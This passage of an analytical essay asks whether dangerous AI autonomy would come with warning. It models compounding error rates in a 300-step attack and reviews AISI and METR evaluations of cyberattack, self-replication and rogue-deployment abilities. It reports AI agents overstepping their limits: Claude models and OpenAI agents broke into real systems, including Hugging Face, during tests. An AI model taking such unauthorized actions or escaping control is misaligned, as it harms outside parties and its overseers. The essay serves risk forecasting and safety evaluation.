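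Hidden errors will probably become less frequent, since agents have improved at code quality and at designing evaluations. But if they fall more slowly than detectable errors, they will eventually cause most failures, and horizons on messy work will then grow only as fast as hidden errors decline. When work is messy mainly because of missing context or awkward tools, agents can get more information and try again, so horizons are more likely to trail benchmark horizons by a fixed lag. For work that depends on judgment, current data don't support any particular doubling time.

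## Would dangerous autonomy arrive with warning?

Dangerous autonomy is an agent's ability to complete, without human help, a long task that could cause severe harm. Evaluators look mainly for self-replication, long cyberattacks and unsupervised AI research. A self-replicating agent would copy its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to computers its developer doesn't control, and keep the copies running. In a long cyberattack, an agent breaks into a network and works through dozens of steps on several machines. The danger from unsupervised AI research is less direct. AI that improves AI without human direction could quickly produce systems that nobody has tested or knows how to control.

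Some of these tasks resemble benchmarks more than others. Hacking provides the clear feedback that agents use best, because an attacker who steals a password can find out at once whether it works. Self-replication includes messier steps, such as passing an identity check to rent a server, and research depends on judgment. We should therefore expect agents to become dangerous at hacking first.

### A 300-step attack

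Suppose an attack takes 300 steps, any error ruins the attempt, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. A single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time. A tester who runs the agent six times, as METR does on each of its tasks, has a 74% chance of seeing only failures. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success.

The table shows how these numbers change as the error rate halves:

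| Error rate per step | Average steps before the first error | Success in one attempt | Chance that six tests all fail | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 | 0.0005% | almost 100% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.2% | 99% | 21% |
| 1% | 94 | 5% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 155 | 22% | 22% | almost 100% |
| 0.25% | 211 | 47% | 2% | almost 100% |

The last two columns show why dangerous autonomy could seem to arrive abruptly. At a 2% error rate, six tests would almost certainly all fail, and a developer might conclude that the attack was out of reach. At 1%, six tests would still probably all fail, but an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. If error rates halve every 3.6 months, this attacker's chance of success rises from 10% to 90% in about three months. For an attacker with only one attempt, the same rise takes 16 months.

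The second column shows why there could still be warning. The average number of steps completed roughly doubles each of the first two times the error rate halves, even though the whole attack almost never succeeds. The same agents would also be getting better at shorter attacks. An agent with a 4% error rate completes 29% of 30-step attacks. Scoring only whether the whole attack succeeds would hide this progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with emergent abilities.

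Even six failed runs are useful if the tester records where each one went wrong. At a 1% error rate, six runs would typically include about 565 correct steps in total before their first errors. From these counts, the tester could estimate the error rate at about 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 2.3%. The chance of completing the attack would then be between 0.1% and 31%. That range is too wide for a good forecast, but it shows that six failures don't rule out a successful attack. If the later steps were harder than the earlier ones, the estimate would overstate the agent's chances.

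### Cheap retries and costly failures

The attacker's advantage in this example depends on failure being cheap. Suppose that each failure has some chance, d, of ending the whole effort, for instance because defenders notice and lock the agent out. If a single attempt succeeds with probability S, the chance that the effort eventually succeeds is

S / (S + (1 − S)d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the effort, the overall chance of success is about 9%. It rises to 34% if each failure has a 10% chance of ending the effort, and to 84% if that chance is 1%.

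Dangerous autonomy therefore arrives earlier if attackers can retry without penalty, and later if failures can stop them for good. An attacker with 100 penalty-free attempts has an even chance of success once the error rate falls to 1.6%. For the same chance, the error rate must fall to about 0.37% if half of all failures stop the attacker for good, and to 0.23% if the attacker has only one attempt. If the error rate halves every 3.6 months, 100 penalty-free attempts bring the danger forward by about ten months compared with a single attempt. Defenders who permanently stop the attacker after half of all failures delay it by nearly eight months, without making the agent any less capable. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but GPT-5's repeated runs on METR's tasks showed that they often aren't.

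### Cyber tests

Much of the public evidence on long cyberattacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

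Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps was a warning that a complete attack was close. If all the steps were equally hard and any error ended the attempt, that average would imply about a 22% chance of completing the attack. This estimate is rough because agents can recover from errors and AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens. The warning was also short, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only about two months before it announced Mythos Preview.

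Progress was visible earlier on shorter tasks. In capture-the-flag challenges, an agent must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden "flag". No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% a year later. This rise was faster than METR's results would suggest. With GPT-5's success curve and a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 10% to 73% would take about 20 months.

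Later results on The Last Ones were mixed. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When AISI tested Mythos Preview again, it succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. If the true success rate had not changed, an improvement at least this large would occur about 18% of the time.

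In the same round of tests, Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, although AISI counts only seven steps in it, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. In April, Mythos Preview had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office network, before it reached the industrial equipment.

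### From no successes to nothing but successes

Progress on the next test looks much more abrupt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

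With 11 successes in 11 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate was at least 76%. In the compounding model, raising the success rate from 10% to 76% takes about three halvings of the error rate, or 11 months at the recent pace. AISI published its results no more than five months after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

This comparison probably exaggerates the speed of progress. Sol is a cheaper line of models than Astra, and AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The count of complete solutions also doesn't measure Sol's partial progress.

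The Astra models may have succeeded because they had a new skill, not only because they made fewer mistakes. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. A steady trend in error rates would not have predicted when a model would first do original security research.

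The conditions also favoured the models. OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards and some of Windows' own protections were off. A configuration mistake let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to respond to alarms. A failed move therefore did little to set an agent back, whereas on a guarded network it might have ended the attack.

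Retries were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or human help might improve them.

### Self-replication and AI research

A full test of self-replication would mean letting an agent escape, so evaluators test the parts separately. *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025), from AISI, divides the task into obtaining resources, copying out model weights, running copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 counting only the hardest version of each. This is a low bar, since pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds,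 and an agent that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts would reach 50%.

The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would survive for long. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models was a credible threat at the time. AISI later reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report that success on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Scores on the individual tasks therefore gave warning years in advance, though they don't show how often an agent could complete all the tasks in a row.

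In May 2026, METR looked at a similar danger inside AI companies, the "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. After studying the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

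The early warning for AI research may already have come. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give warning before automated research becomes dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, after nearly four more months of accelerated progress at Anthropic.

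### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some dangerous behaviour is rare enough that a developer might miss it in testing, but common enough to appear once millions of people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed a way to predict it from a small sample. They first estimate the probability that each test question will produce the behaviour. This probability is tiny for most questions but much larger for a few, which account for most of the risk.

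A larger sample of questions will tend to include more dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of a dangerous response to any question in a sample grows regularly with the number of questions, as extreme value theory (the statistics of record highs and lows) predicts. They extrapolated that pattern to samples up to a thousand times larger. The method worked for several kinds of behaviour, including helping users make dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would gain the model power.

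The method is harder to use for long tasks. Estimating the probability of a single answer takes little compute, but each attempt at a 300-step attack might take many hours. The forecasts are also about one model given more questions of the same kind, so they can't be used to predict what its successor will do.

Testers can estimate an agent's success rate on a long task by dividing the task at milestones and measuring each stage separately. Suppose an agent reaches the first milestone in 50% of runs, the second in 20% of runs started from the first, and the end in 10% of runs started from the second. Its overall success rate is then about 1%. Testers can measure each stage's rate with a few dozen to a hundred runs, but they would need about 300 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one complete success. However, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024),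 Højmark and colleagues found that this approach underestimated the true success rate on many tasks, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

Anthropic's records show how much a rare behaviour can depend on circumstances. The company found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the tests were simulations with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents, or one in 47,000. Someone who ran 1,000 tests under the same conditions would have had only a 2% chance of seeing one.

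Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many other kinds of testing and training. Apart from a fourth incident it had found in the meantime, it found nothing of similar severity. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. A forecast based on ordinary use would probably have missed them, because the danger came from an unusual situation rather than a larger number of ordinary ones.

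### Would anyone notice the warning?

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, a Claude model broke into a real system. Anthropic had a record of it but did not discover the break-in until August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had missed a group of tests that also had internet access.

METR says that measuring a model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by only about 9% in two weeks. Saturation and cheating are bigger problems than testing time, because they can leave a frontier model's horizon uncertain by several doublings however quickly METR measures it.

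Reviewing and publishing the evidence takes longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covered the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one. METR's two reviews followed on 20 October and 5 November, 14 and 16 weeks after the date they covered. At the recent pace, horizons would have about doubled by then. Anthropic's report also lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

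In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own was low. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were also not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

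An assurance based on agents' limited capability lasts only until the next large improvement. If agents become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the same evidence about safeguards and training would no longer support a judgment of low risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

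Redactions had a greater effect on METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that the people who saw it found ambiguous. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop on this basis. It also says it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

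Experts who follow the field closely have repeatedly been surprised. AISI has raised its forecasts of AI's cyber ability several times this year. It spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected AI to accelerate research substantially, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even when people have enough measurements for a warning, they can fail to believe what a simple extrapolation implies.

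### Warnings from real incidents

Some of the clearest warnings in 2026 came from real incidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was already testing how well these agents could hack, so the main surprise was that they used this ability on an outside company without authorization. Tests of an agent's abilities give little warning of how it will choose to use them.

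AISI had a similar experience in its own tests, which it reported in August. It tested seven models on two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs, and gave the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and systems.

These incidents did get attention. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), given on 30 September, discussed the Hugging Face break-in within three months of the event. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. A visible incident can evidently prompt a faster response than a rising score, but we can't count on the first serious incident being small enough to learn from.

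### Is there enough time to respond?

Technical safeguards can change within weeks or months. After its August incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most testing by 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Several teams had worked on this first phase of changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

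OpenAI acted on a warning before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. It judged that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and AISI's results supported that rating. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted fuller access to its hacking abilities.

Such safeguards work only while a company controls the model. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and remove the protections, and nobody can recall them. In July, AISI estimated that the best of these open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on offensive cyber tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model did about as well on three new simulated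 networks as Claude Mythos 5 had in June. When a closed model first completes a dangerous task, defenders may therefore have about half a year before the same ability is freely available.

Laws take longer to come into force. In January 2025, California legislators introduced SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect a year later. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but its rules for general-purpose AI models only began to apply in August 2025.

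At the recent pace, success at a task that allows only one attempt goes from rare to routine in 16 to 28 months, depending on the shape of the success curve. That is long enough to pass a law like California's but not one like the AI Act. With 100 attempts and no penalty for failure, success at the 300-step attack goes from rare to routine in about three months, which is enough time to tighten access to a model but not to pass a law.

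A law could still help if it were already in force and required action at an early milestone. In the 300-step example, waiting for the first complete success in testing would be too late, because an attacker with 100 attempts would probably have succeeded already. Waiting until agents complete a third of the steps on average would also be too late. To give seven months' notice, the law would have to require action when agents complete an average of only 24 of the 300 steps and a full attack still succeeds about once in 200,000 attempts.
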